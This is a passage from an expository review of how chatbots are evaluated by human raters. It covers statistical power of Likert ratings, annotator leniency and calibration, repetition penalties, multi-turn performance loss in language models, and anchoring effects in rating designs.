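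Researchers can average each annotator's judgments before testing, or use a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates the variation between annotators and between texts separately. They can also collect one judgment on each of many texts instead of several on each of a few. Steen and Markert found that this gave more statistical power for summaries, given the same total number of judgments. Live chats already have this design, since every annotator produces a new conversation. For whole-dialogue comparisons, researchers can show each pair of logs to only one person and use more pairs.

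### How large published experiments are

The PersonaChat evaluation collected 100 dialogues per model, and its engagingness scores had SDs of up to 1.4. Bias and noise with SDs of 1 each would also produce a combined SD of about 1.4. With 100 ratings per bot and an SD of 1.4, an experiment has about 52% power to detect a gap of 0.4 points and about 17% power to detect a gap of 0.2.

Low power also inflates the significant differences that researchers find. In this example, an observed gap has to be at least 0.39 points to count as significant. When the true gap is 0.2, only experiments with large chance errors reach that threshold, and those that favour the better bot show an average gap of 0.5. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will think the improvement is two and a half times as large as it is.

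Card and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in papers from EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language technology. They found 41 papers that used Likert ratings to compare a new model with the best earlier one. In 69% of the experiments, annotators judged 100 or fewer items, and most commonly each item received three ratings. The researchers then used the variation in their six datasets to simulate experiments of different sizes. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, 100 items and three annotators gave enough power only to detect gaps of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is twice the gap in the worked case. Even with unusually low variation, detecting a gap of 0.2 points on a five-point scale would take ten or more ratings per item.

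Many papers don't report enough for readers to check whether they collected enough judgments. Card and colleagues examined 97 human evaluations, some of which didn't use Likert ratings, and only 24% reported any significance test. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarisation systems published between 2017 and 2019 and found that only 26 fully described how the work was divided among annotators. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a 2021 survey in which 23% of text-generation papers tested their results for significance and the median evaluation covered 100 texts. These surveys are several years old and most of the experiments in them were not about dialogue, but they show that small samples were common when Li, Weston and Roller wrote. Studies that found no significant differences with Likert ratings may often have collected too few ratings to detect them.

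### Whether Likert scores can be averaged

All the calculations for ratings assume that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but a Likert scale guarantees only the order of the scores. If an annotator uses 5 only for something extraordinary, a bot that gets a 3 and a 5 may be better than one that gets two 4s, although both average 4. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2019 survey in which 31 of 38 papers using Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one justified it.

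They also point out that averages can mislead even if the steps between scores are equal. Suppose an annotator's true opinion is a number between 0 and 5, and the annotator rounds it up to a whole score. Every conversation with bot X is worth 3.0 to the annotator, so X always gets a 3. Half the conversations with bot Y are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. On average, the annotator prefers X by 0.4 points (3.0 to 2.6), but Y's average score is 0.5 points higher (3.5 to 3.0).

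Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this kind of reversal can happen only when the true gap is less than one point, but most gaps worth running an experiment to detect are that small. The example is contrived, though. If the quality of each bot's conversations varies smoothly across several points of the scale, rounding up adds about half a point to both averages, so the error nearly cancels when they are compared. Unequal steps between points on the scale are harder to dismiss, because collecting more ratings does not make them equal.

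To test the effect in practice, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowdworkers read stories by four sizes of the language model GPT-3 and by human writers, and rate them from 1 to 5. The workers also used *system-level probabilistic assessment*, a method the researchers proposed, in which a person reads five stories from each of two writers and states the percentage chance that one is the better writer. The researchers expected five results: each model should beat the next smaller one, humans should beat the smallest model, and humans and the largest model should tie. The new method produced all five results, while the ratings produced two and significantly favoured the largest model over the human writers.

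This is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems. The average ratings put the four models in the expected order, but two of the three gaps, of 0.32 and 0.24 points, were not significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky calculate that all their tests had power close to 1, which would mean that too little data was not the reason. But they based this calculation on the gaps they had observed, which Card and colleagues advise against. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the results, because when a gap is not significant, the test has less than 50% power to detect a gap of that size. The expected tie between the largest model and the human writers came from a study in which readers could not tell the model's text from human text, but readers can still prefer one text without being able to tell which is human.

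Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, analyse ratings with an *ordered probit* model, which assumes that an annotator has a continuous opinion and that thresholds divide it into scores. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps between scores can have any width. They fitted the model to existing ratings, used it to simulate experiments, and analysed each experiment both with this model and with one that assumes equal steps. The ordered probit model had more statistical power in every setting, and with 50 items it did about as well as the other model did with 100.

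If that held generally, researchers could halve the cost of many rating experiments by changing a few lines of code. But the artificial data came from the same kind of model that won, which gave that model an advantage. Its gain on real chatbot ratings would depend on how uneven people's steps between rating points are. Forced choices avoid this problem because annotators only have to know which conversation they liked more.

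### Getting more from each prompt

Choosing better prompts can also increase the statistical power of a single-turn comparison, because some prompts distinguish between bots much better than others. Almost any reply to "Not really" is acceptable, so votes on those replies do little to show which bot is better. Sedoc and Ungar find the useful prompts with *item response theory*, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the quality of questions at the same time.

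In their version, each pair of bots takes the place of a student and each prompt takes the place of a question. The "ability" θ is how much better one bot is than the other. Three annotators usually vote on each prompt, and the net result runs from −3 to 3. The probability that the result reaches a given level is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *k*)))

where *k* is the difficulty of reaching that level on this prompt, and *a* is the prompt's discrimination. Simplified to a single vote with θ = 1 and *k* = 0, a prompt with a discrimination of 0.2 gives the better bot a 55% chance of winning, and one with a discrimination of 2 gives it an 88% chance. By the earlier formula, an experiment made up of the first kind of prompt would need nearly 800 votes, and one made up of the second kind about a dozen.

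Sedoc and Ungar applied the method to the 200 questions that Vinyals and Le had used. The list contained near-duplicates, such as "are you a leader or a follower?" and its reverse, and they removed six prompts whose votes were highly correlated with those of other prompts. They then used 19 comparisons between bots to choose the prompts that best distinguished them, and tested the selection on a twentieth. The best 100 prompts gave as precise an estimate of the difference between the bots as the full set did, while 100 random prompts gave a clearly less precise one. On a second set, taken from film dialogue, they cut 1,000 prompts to 150 with almost no loss. Comparing strong bots required different prompts from comparing weak ones, just as testing good students requires harder exam questions.

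The method needs votes from earlier comparisons before it can reduce the number of new ones, and *Don't Forget Your ABC's* notes that Sedoc and Ungar did not compare it with existing ways of evaluating dialogue. It also does not estimate each annotator's tendencies, which would take many more votes per person. Most importantly, Sedoc and Ungar tested it on single-turn prompts. They say it could extend to whole conversations, but a live chat has no fixed prompt to select, and a prompt that separates two bots well on their first reply may be useless for finding which one repeats itself by the sixth.

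## Experiments that alter how a chatbot behaves over a conversation

See and colleagues tested 28 configurations of a chatbot, varying how often it repeated itself and several other behaviors, and measured how people's ratings changed. More than 100 crowdworkers per configuration chatted with the bot and filled in the eight-item questionnaire. Seven questions used a scale from 1 to 4, and the question about repetition had three options. The researchers then calibrated the scores. Seventeen of the configurations used the same trained network, so any real difference between their ratings comes from how they selected words.

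### How the researchers suppressed repetition

The chatbot was a neural network trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on PersonaChat. It wrote each reply one word at a time, giving every word in its vocabulary a probability at each step. The ordinary version used *beam search*, which keeps the 20 most probable unfinished replies and extends each one. It often produced generic sentences such as "What music do you like?". A sentence that is a safe choice at the second turn is usually still safe at the fourth.

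To discourage repetition, the researchers changed how the program scored each possible next word:

score = log(probability) + *w* × *f*

Here *f* is 1 if the word would complete a *bigram*, a pair of neighbouring words, that the bot had used in an earlier reply, and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* is negative. Setting it to −3.5 has the same effect as multiplying the word's probability by about 0.03. If the bot has asked "Do you have any pets?", the word "you" becomes much less likely to follow "do" in its later replies. Setting *w* to −∞ prevents the bot from repeating any bigram from its earlier replies.

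The researchers tried several strengths. Their main controlled model combined the −3.5 penalty with a ban on repeating content words.

| Version | Bigrams repeated from earlier turns | Engagingness (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no penalty | 46.85% | 2.29 |
| Penalty of −0.5 | 19.70% | 2.54 |
| Penalty of −1.25 | 4.62% | 2.82 |
| Penalty of −3.5 | 0.75% | 2.93 |
| Infinite penalty | 0.00% | 2.87 |
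| Main controlled model | 0.73% | 2.82 |
| Humans | 4.65% | 3.04 |

Nearly half of the bigrams in the ordinary version's replies had already appeared in its earlier replies. Engagingness rose as repetition fell, and most of the gain had occurred by the point where the bot repeated itself about as often as people do. Each calibrated score is uncertain by about 0.1 points, so the differences among the four least repetitive versions are too small to interpret.

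### The effect on every rating

Controlling repetition improved the scores for all eight qualities, including some that seem to have little to do with it:

| Quality | Beam search | Main controlled model | Human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition (1–3) | 2.08 | 2.86 | 2.79 |
| Engagingness | 2.29 | 2.82 | 3.04 |
| Interestingness | 2.29 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Listening | 2.47 | 3.10 | 3.32 |
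| Fluency | 3.09 | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| Making sense | 3.35 | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Humanness | 1.71 | 2.40 | 3.35 |
| Inquisitiveness (3 is best) | 2.42 | 2.62 | 2.44 |

Multi-turn Likert ratings therefore detected this fault easily. With the uncalibrated averages and standard deviations, the earlier formula for ratings gives about 49 ratings per bot for 80% power on engagingness, and only about 10 on the direct question about repetition. Annotator bias and noise may still hide smaller differences between bots.

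The penalty changed more than repetition. The share of replies containing a question fell from 81% to 50%, and replies became more closely related to the user's last message, matching human replies on an automatic measure. Some of the improvement in listening may come from these changes. See and colleagues did not compare the two models in a single-turn test, so the experiment does not directly show what such a test would have missed.

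After the researchers also adjusted how often the bot asked questions, its uncalibrated engagingness score was 3.1. This matched the score of Lost in Conversation, the ConvAI2 winner, which was trained on about 12 times as much data.

### Differences that the ratings hardly registered

See and colleagues also tried to make the bot less bland. In some versions, they changed the scoring formula to favour rare words. In others, they labelled the training replies by word rarity and trained the network to produce replies at a chosen level of rarity. They expected people to find the versions with rarer words more interesting, but the interestingness ratings barely changed.

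The researchers then asked crowdworkers to compare two whole saved chats, one with a more specific version of the chatbot and one with the main controlled model, and choose the more interesting speaker. They collected 500 choices for each comparison and kept about 300 after removing unreliable workers.

| More specific version | Change in interestingness rating | Win rate for interestingness |
|---|---|---|
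| Strong preference for rare words | +0.09 | 84.1% |
| Moderate preference for rare words | +0.10 | 75.5% |
| Trained to be specific | −0.03 | 56.2% |

All three win rates were significantly above 50%, even for the version with the slightly lower rating. The researchers give two explanations. Interestingness is more subjective than repetition, so it is hard to calibrate across annotators. The crowdworkers may also have rated the task instead of the bot, since there is a limit to how interesting a chat between two invented personas can be.

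The first explanation resembles Li, Weston and Roller's complaint about annotators, but bias and noise are unlikely to account for such a large discrepancy. In the simple model used earlier for sample sizes, an 84.1% win rate requires a true gap of 1.41 times the SD of the noise. The interestingness scores had an SD of about 0.86. Even if half of their variance came from annotator bias, the remaining noise would have an SD of about 0.6, and the two average ratings should differ by about 0.85 points. The observed gap was 0.09, with an uncertainty of about 0.17. Noise makes the average ratings less precise, but it doesn't systematically shrink the gap between them.

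The wording of the questions supports the second explanation. The rating question asked how interesting or boring the *conversation* was, while the comparison asked which *speaker* was more interesting. Human partners scored nearly a full point higher than the controlled model on humanness but only 0.08 points higher on interestingness, as one would expect if many annotators were rating the exercise.

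Besides comparing two bots at once, the evaluation used annotators who read the conversations instead of taking part in them, and it asked about the speaker instead of the conversation. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from the comparison. A high win rate for interestingness also doesn't mean that a bot is better overall. The version that won 84.1% of comparisons scored lower than the controlled model on fluency (3.34 against 3.53) and on making sense (3.41 against 3.58) among people who had chatted with it.

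Annotators also tolerated frequent questions. One configuration asked a question in 99.5% of its replies, compared with 28.8% in human text, but only 11.9% of annotators said it asked too much about them. It scored 2.74 for engagingness, while a version that asked questions in 65.7% of its replies scored 2.99. Annotators may have enjoyed the constant questions less without identifying them as the problem, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance. The task told the speakers to get to know each other, and See and colleagues suspect that people would be less patient in an ordinary conversation.

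### Two bots that could not sustain a longer chat

Some faults may need more than six turns to show. In a pilot for *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, ten students held open-ended chats of 30 messages, counting both sides, with six chatbots chosen for their leading results on various dialogue tasks. The students rated each chat from 1 to 5. Four of the bots averaged between 3.3 and 4.1. DukeNet, built for knowledge-based conversation, averaged 1.9 over nine chats, and CEM, built for empathetic replies, averaged 1.1 over twelve.

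The researchers considered both bots capable of reasonable single replies, but dropped them from the main study because they could not hold a satisfying conversation. The pilot was small, but its few ratings were enough to identify these two bots as unusable in conversation. It did not include a single-turn test of the same six bots. Length may not have been the only problem, because a bot built for one kind of exchange may struggle when students can talk about anything.

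### A language model and a scriptwriter over 23 turns

These chatbots were much weaker than the language models people talk to now. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, compared a small language model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, with a human scriptwriter. They used a negotiation exercise in which the user's lines were fixed and the other character spoke 23 times. Each of the 38 participants judged about half of those turns, choosing between the human line and the model's alternative, and later rated both.

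The scriptwriter's lines and the model's replies received similar ratings for overall quality at the start, but the gap then widened in the scriptwriter's favour by 0.029 points per turn on a five-point scale, or about 0.64 points over the whole scene. Lu and colleagues describe this as a decline in the model's replies. According to their fitted coefficients, however, the gap widened mostly because the scriptwriter's lines gained 0.027 points per turn, while the model's replies lost only 0.002.

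Most participants preferred the human line at 20 of the 23 turns, but the model's share of the choices showed no significant trend. The experiment could easily have missed a trend, because only about 19 people voted at each turn and the model's share varied between 5% and 68%. The result therefore doesn't show that choices are less sensitive than ratings to a change over time.

The fixed user lines also put the model at a disadvantage. At turn 12, where the model got 5% of the votes, the scriptwriter's character offers a free consultant for two weeks, while the model's character refuses to give discounts. In the next line, the user appreciates the suggestion, which makes sense only after the scriptwriter's line. This problem would not arise in a live conversation, where the user would respond to what the model wrote.

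### Losing track of a task

Larger experiments have used tasks with checkable answers. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) kept each task the same but changed how the user presented it. They split 600 instructions into pieces and had another language model play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. The answer is five hours, but if the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered three.

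Across 15 models and six kinds of task, splitting an instruction over multiple turns lowered scores by an average of 39% compared with giving it all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller experiment with two models, spreading the information over just two turns was enough to lower performance.

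The researchers ran each conversation ten times to separate what a model can do from how reliably it does it. The 90th-percentile score, which measures performance when things go well, fell by only 16%. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The same model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail in the next, even though the user supplied the same facts in both.

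Such luck is part of the noise term *e* in the earlier model of a score, so some of the variation in ratings that critics attribute to annotators may come from the bot. More careful annotators would not remove that part of the variation, and a single-turn test could make the bot seem more dependable than it is in conversation.

Laban and colleagues traced the failures to several behaviors. Models attempted a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on their earlier wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Long replies added more assumptions. Repeating all the user's information in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when it received the full instruction at the start.

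The simulated users were unlike real ones. They revealed facts in small pieces and did not dispute wrong answers, as a person might. But they always supplied everything the model needed and stayed on topic, so the researchers think losses with real users are probably larger.

Newer models still have the problem, though some have it less. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li et al.) used the same setup and found that scores fell by 19.3 points for GPT-4o, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok scored highest when given full instructions, but its score fell more than Luna's, so ranking the models on single messages did not predict how much their scores would fall over a conversation.

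In those experiments, the user only added information. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulated users who also changed their minds. Such a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, add that they are vegan, switch the location to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table. Each conversation included up to six changes and ended with a request that matched an existing test question, so the researchers could use the original answer key.

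| Task | GPT-5.5, single message | GPT-5.5, changing requests | Gemini 3.1 Pro, single message | Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 99.0% | 80.5% | 98.0% | 82.0% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Web research | 65.0% | 57.0% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| Software repair | 86.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 84.0% |

GPT-5.5's performance fell most in maths, where it had been nearly perfect. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since there were 200 maths problems but only 50 software tasks.

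Researchers disagree about what causes these losses. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes them to misunderstandings between user and model rather than a basic lack of ability. It addresses them with a second model that rewrites the user's ambiguous messages as explicit instructions, and it argues that larger models alone would not be enough. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that a self-training method recovered 75–100% of the multi-turn loss in several models, though the smallest lost some single-turn performance. Spreading a task over several turns therefore does not inevitably cause the loss, and one model's score may be a poor guide to how its successor performs.

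*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) came closer to ordinary use by testing chatbots on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score from a judge fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. By the second follow-up, GPT-5's lead had shrunk from 17.0 points to 8.8. Testing only first answers would have identified the better model but overstated its lead on later questions. The study did not present the same questions both as first questions and as follow-ups, so scores may have fallen because the follow-ups were harder.

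*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn coding conversations in which requirements kept changing. In 40–73% of tasks, depending on the model, some behaviour that had worked stopped working, and later turns rarely restored it. A user who checked only the newest feature could miss the loss.

### Repetition now, and the faults that remain

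Crude repetition still occurs in some settings. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many conversations between two models became repetitive after some steps, though a limit of 50 tokens (short pieces of text) often cut replies off mid-sentence. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) reports that models strongly tend to produce redundant utterances when they simulate a conversation one turn at a time. Evaluations that use self-chat may therefore be misleading, since a loop between two models may not occur with a human partner.

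Speech models may be more vulnerable. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports exploratory tests of nine additional models, seven of which eventually began repeating themselves on long inputs. Each model was tested on only one sequence and with a different procedure, so the result does not give a failure rate.

A chatbot can also repeat itself in a less obvious way, by using the same tactics in successive replies. People often rate a language model's single supportive reply as more empathic than a human's. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied whole conversations in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. They trained a program to recognise ten supportive tactics, such as validating feelings, asking a question or giving advice, and applied it to consecutive replies.

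Models repeated a tactic from one reply in the next 50–56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. Models gave advice in 64–89% of their turns. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning found almost no difference between models and humans, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the repetition. Users were somewhat less willing to return after conversations in which tactics were repeated more (a correlation of −0.29). This is weak evidence that repetition does harm, because an unhelpful conversation could cause both the repetition and the reluctance to return. The models were also old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2), and the human conversations came from a different collection.

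For newer models, the clearest catalogue of multi-turn faults comes from Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*. They studied failures of a large Chinese chatbot and identified six recurring kinds:

- forgetting a detail that the user mentioned in passing
- missing some of the instructions that have accumulated
- using a value that the user has since changed
- choosing the wrong item from several similar ones
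- acting before the agreed conditions are met
- misunderstanding what a word such as "it" refers to

Ye and colleagues checked how common these six kinds of fault were in another sample, drawn from conversations already suspected of having problems. Of the 1,354 conversations with a substantial fault, 643 (47.5%) contained one of the six. Most of the others involved invented facts, failed tools, poor subject knowledge, or safety and refusal problems. Repetition is not one of the six, although the researchers' category of failed generations may include some cases of it.

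They then wrote 209 test conversations of 12 to 76 turns. GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. The researchers selected the tests from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, and all were in Chinese, so this result is not an estimate of how often the model fails in everyday use. Letting the models reason for longer helped with most of the faults but did little to stop them from acting too early.

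Some of these faults would be hard for an annotator to notice. In one test, the user complains that the couch is covered in cat hair and, dozens of turns later, asks for ten flowers that are easy to grow. A typical bad answer includes lilies, which are poisonous to cats. In a similar task, Grok 4.5 took account of the cat and the danger of lilies but still recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. Noticing this kind of mistake is harder than noticing that a bot has asked about hobbies twice, because the annotator has to remember the cat and know which plants are poisonous. A user who asks for such a list may not know that.

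## Experiments on annotators: leniency, anchoring and rating scales

A low score can come from a bad chat or a strict annotator. Researchers can measure the annotators' effect by having different people rate the same bots, or by changing the scale and checking whether judgments change. Experiments of both kinds confirm that annotators differ a good deal in leniency, but give less support to the idea that these differences make ratings useless.

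### Forty-one annotators and one network

Kulikov and colleagues trained one neural network on PersonaChat and tested it with three methods of choosing words. Greedy search took the most probable word at each step. Beam search kept the five most probable unfinished replies. Iterative beam search ran beam search 15 times, steered each run away from replies that earlier runs had explored, and used the most probable reply it found. Crowdworkers chatted for at least five or six turns with one of these versions or with another person, then scored the conversation from 1 to 4. The scale had an even number of points so that nobody could choose a middle score. The 41 annotators took part in 201 conversations, about 50 with each version and 50 with a human partner.

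The researchers plotted the scores each annotator gave to the greedy version, and three annotators' averages differed clearly from one another even though all three had rated the same system. Chance explains some of this, because no annotator could hold more than six chats with any one version. If a version's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, an average of six can easily be off by 0.4 points.

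### Estimating leniency step by step

To remove these differences, Kulikov and colleagues used a Bayesian calibration, built on the earlier model of a score as quality plus bias plus noise. It starts from assumptions about what is plausible and revises them in the light of the scores:

1. Before any ratings, a bot's quality could lie almost anywhere on the scale, and most annotators are within a point of neutral.
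2. A computer program draws random combinations of qualities and biases, favouring those that make the observed scores likely. The researchers kept 150 draws.
3. A bot's calibrated score is its average quality across the draws, and the spread of the draws measures the remaining uncertainty.

A simplified case shows what the program does with one person. Suppose the bot's quality is already known to be 2.6, and an annotator's scores for it average 3.6. The annotator might be lenient or might have had good chats. With bias and noise SDs of 1, the best estimate of the bias after *n* chats is

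estimated bias = *n* / (*n* + 1) × (average score − bot's quality)

After one chat the estimate is 0.5, so half of the extra point counts as leniency and half as luck. After five chats it is 0.83. The SD of the estimate after *n* chats is 1/√(*n* + 1), which is 0.71 points after one chat and 0.41 after five. Annotators in this experiment averaged about five chats across all versions, so the calibration could separate very lenient people from very strict ones but could not make finer distinctions.

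Calibration also needs annotators whose work overlaps. If one group rates only bot A and another rates only bot B, a high average for A could mean a good bot or a lenient group, and no calculation can separate the two. Machine translation research offers a remedy. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), every evaluator scored a shared set of translations. If an evaluator scored that set above the consensus, the researchers treated the evaluator as too lenient and lowered their scores to match. A chatbot team could do the same with a few saved conversations, provided that people are as lenient when they read a chat as when they take part in one.

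### What the calibration changed

| | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 2.30 ± 0.24 |
| Beam search | 2.67 ± 0.86 | 2.70 ± 0.27 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 ± 0.90 | 2.67 ± 0.23 |
| Human partner | 3.62 ± 0.71 | 3.37 ± 0.22 |

The ± figures in the two columns measure different things, as Kulikov and colleagues warn in a footnote. In the raw column, ± is the SD of individual scores, and in the calibrated column it is the uncertainty of the estimated quality. Comparing them directly could wrongly suggest that calibration removed three quarters of the noise. For a fairer comparison, we can divide each raw SD by the square root of the number of conversations, which gives an uncertainty of 0.10 to 0.14 for the raw averages, about half that of the calibrated scores. This simple calculation ignores that the same people gave several of the scores, whereas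 the calibration accounts for this and also assumes rather a lot of noise.

Calibration reversed the order of the top two bots, beam search and iterative beam search, but the new gap is only 0.03 points. With 150 random draws, each calibrated score could shift by about 0.02 if the researchers reran the program. The raw gap of 0.13 was also well within chance, so the two bots were statistically tied both before and after calibration.

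The change for greedy search matters more. It trailed beam search by 0.11 points before calibration and by 0.40 afterwards. If the errors in the two calibrated scores were independent, the uncertainty in the gap would be 0.36, but it is probably smaller because the versions shared annotators. Annotators' marks for individual exchanges agree with the larger gap. After calibration, an estimated 54% of the greedy version's exchanges were bad, compared with 27% for beam search. The raw figures were 38% and 35%.

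The researchers attribute the difference to the search method. But the two beam versions also discarded any candidate reply that repeated a phrase within itself, and the researchers do not describe such a check for greedy search. In one greedy conversation, which they picked at random for publication, the annotator mentioned loving hiking and cuddling with a dog, and the bot answered, "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking." Its next reply mentioned its Mustang twice. The annotator gave the conversation 3 out of 4, above the bot's average.

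The published transcript doesn't include the annotator's other scores, so it's unclear whether a 3 was high or low for this annotator. Either way, the example counts somewhat against the 2019 criticism. The repetition is visible in a single reply, so an annotator making a single-turn comparison would probably have noticed it, but the rating of the whole conversation hardly reflected it.

### How much of a rating comes from the conversation

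In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) measured how much a rating depends on the conversation and how much on the person giving it. They used 200 written dialogues in which one person recommended films to another. After quality checks, they had ratings from 117 crowdworkers, who each read nine dialogues and answered 18 questions about each on a five-point scale, taking the point of view of the person who wanted a film. About five people rated each dialogue.

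The researchers divided the variation in the scores into differences between dialogues, differences in leniency between readers, and everything else. Differences between dialogues made up 30% of the variance for satisfaction and for accuracy, but only 12% for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging the scores of five readers raised these shares to 69% and 41%. One reader's score is therefore a poor measure of a particular dialogue, especially of its social qualities.

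When Müller and colleagues left leniency out of the analysis, the share for a single reader was zero for 17 of the 18 questions. They conclude that differences in leniency had hidden the signal. This is doubtful, because both analyses divide the variance between dialogues by the total variance and so should give about the same result when readers get dialogues at random. A separate measure of agreement gave 0.14 to 0.28, close to the larger figures from the analysis that included leniency, so the zeros may come from a problem in fitting the simpler model.

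Answers to many of the questions were also correlated. Thirteen of the 18 questions fell into three closely related clusters, one of which combined satisfaction, trust, and willingness to use the system and to buy. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, in which a reader's general impression influences every answer. A long questionnaire can therefore provide much less information than its length suggests. The readers judged dialogues between humans in which they had not taken part, so participants in a live chat with a bot may separate the qualities better.

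### A reference reply raises the scores

Li, Weston and Roller also objected that the first bot an annotator meets influences later scores. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh tested a related kind of anchoring, in which people see a reference value before they rate. They gave 77 crowdworkers 50 short Reddit conversations each, with replies from three neural chatbots. The workers rated each reply for readability and coherence, using any number they liked.

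About half of the workers also saw an anchor, which was the human-written reply with a readability and coherence value of 100. The researchers also varied the layout, showing both questions on one screen or one question per screen. Each of the four combinations had 18 to 22 workers. The researchers measured consistency with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when raters fully agree and near 0 when their scores are unrelated.

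| | Average rating, no anchor → anchor | Consistency on readability | Consistency on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 58.92 → 72.94 | 0.74 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| One question per screen | 61.25 → 69.02 | 0.87 → 0.84 | 0.15 → 0.73 |

The anchor raised the average rating by 14 points in one layout and 8 in the other. It also made the workers more consistent in three of the four comparisons. But people who all move towards the same number will agree more even if they judge the replies no better. Without the anchor, the workers had to guess what a score of 60 meant, so part of the effect may come from giving them a common unit rather than from a bias.

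Santhanam and colleagues point out that they cannot separate the effect of the number 100 from that of the human reply beside it. They also looked at whether experienced workers were more susceptible to the anchor. With both questions on one screen, workers who had evaluated conversations before gave average ratings of 38 without the anchor and 74 with it. However, these groups had only five and four people, and the pattern did not hold in the other layout.

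An anchor shared by all the bots in a study does little harm to comparisons between them, because it tends to raise every score. It does harm comparisons between studies, since two teams could test the same bot and report averages 14 points apart because only one showed workers a human reply. This supports the critics' view that ratings from different papers are not comparable. Testing their more specific claim, that the first bot distorts the scores of the next, would require varying the order of whole conversations, but the workers here judged single replies.

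### Likert scales against continuous scales and rankings

Continuous scales had looked clearly better than Likert scales in an earlier experiment. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, used the same kinds of bots and questions, with 40 workers for each of four designs. One group rated replies from 1 to 6. Two groups scored replies relative to a human reply, whose value was fixed at 100 for one group and computed for the other. The last group ranked the three bots' replies from best to worst.

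| | Likert, 1–6 | Relative to 100 | Relative to a computed value | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, consistency | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Readability, exact agreement | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, consistency | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Coherence, exact agreement | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between the two qualities | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

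Readability ratings on the Likert scale scored 0.75 for consistency but only 0.59 for exact agreement. Steady differences in leniency between annotators lower exact agreement but not consistency, so the gap is a sign of annotator bias. Ranking removes these differences, but the workers who ranked replies were no more consistent than those who used the Likert scale.

The scale relative to 100 performed best, and Santhanam and Shaikh recommend continuous scales, but both continuous designs also included a reference reply. In the later experiment, a continuous scale without a reference reply scored 0.74 for readability and 0.76 for coherence when both questions were on the same screen, similar to the Likert scale here. The group was smaller, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from the reference reply.

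The last row of the table suggests a drawback to giving workers a reference value. On the Likert scale, readability and coherence scores were almost unrelated, which is plausible because a bot can write a fluent reply about the wrong topic. With a reference value of 100, their correlation was 0.79. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring. If workers placed both scores near the reference value, they would agree more with one another and distinguish less between the two qualities.

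These consistency figures probably describe a group's average rating, since splitting a group into faster and slower workers gave lower figures for both parts. If so, a figure of 0.75 for 40 workers corresponds to about 0.07 for one worker, and 0.95 corresponds to about 0.32. A design that looks reliable with 40 workers can therefore be nearly useless with three.

### A rating experiment that gave the same answer twice

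The strongest defence of ratings comes from Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. They kept the live chat and the final rating but changed most of the other steps. Each worker talked to six bots in random order, writing at least ten messages to each on a topic the worker chose. After each chat, the worker rated their agreement with seven statements on a slider from 0 to 100, such as that the bot was fun or that it kept repeating itself.

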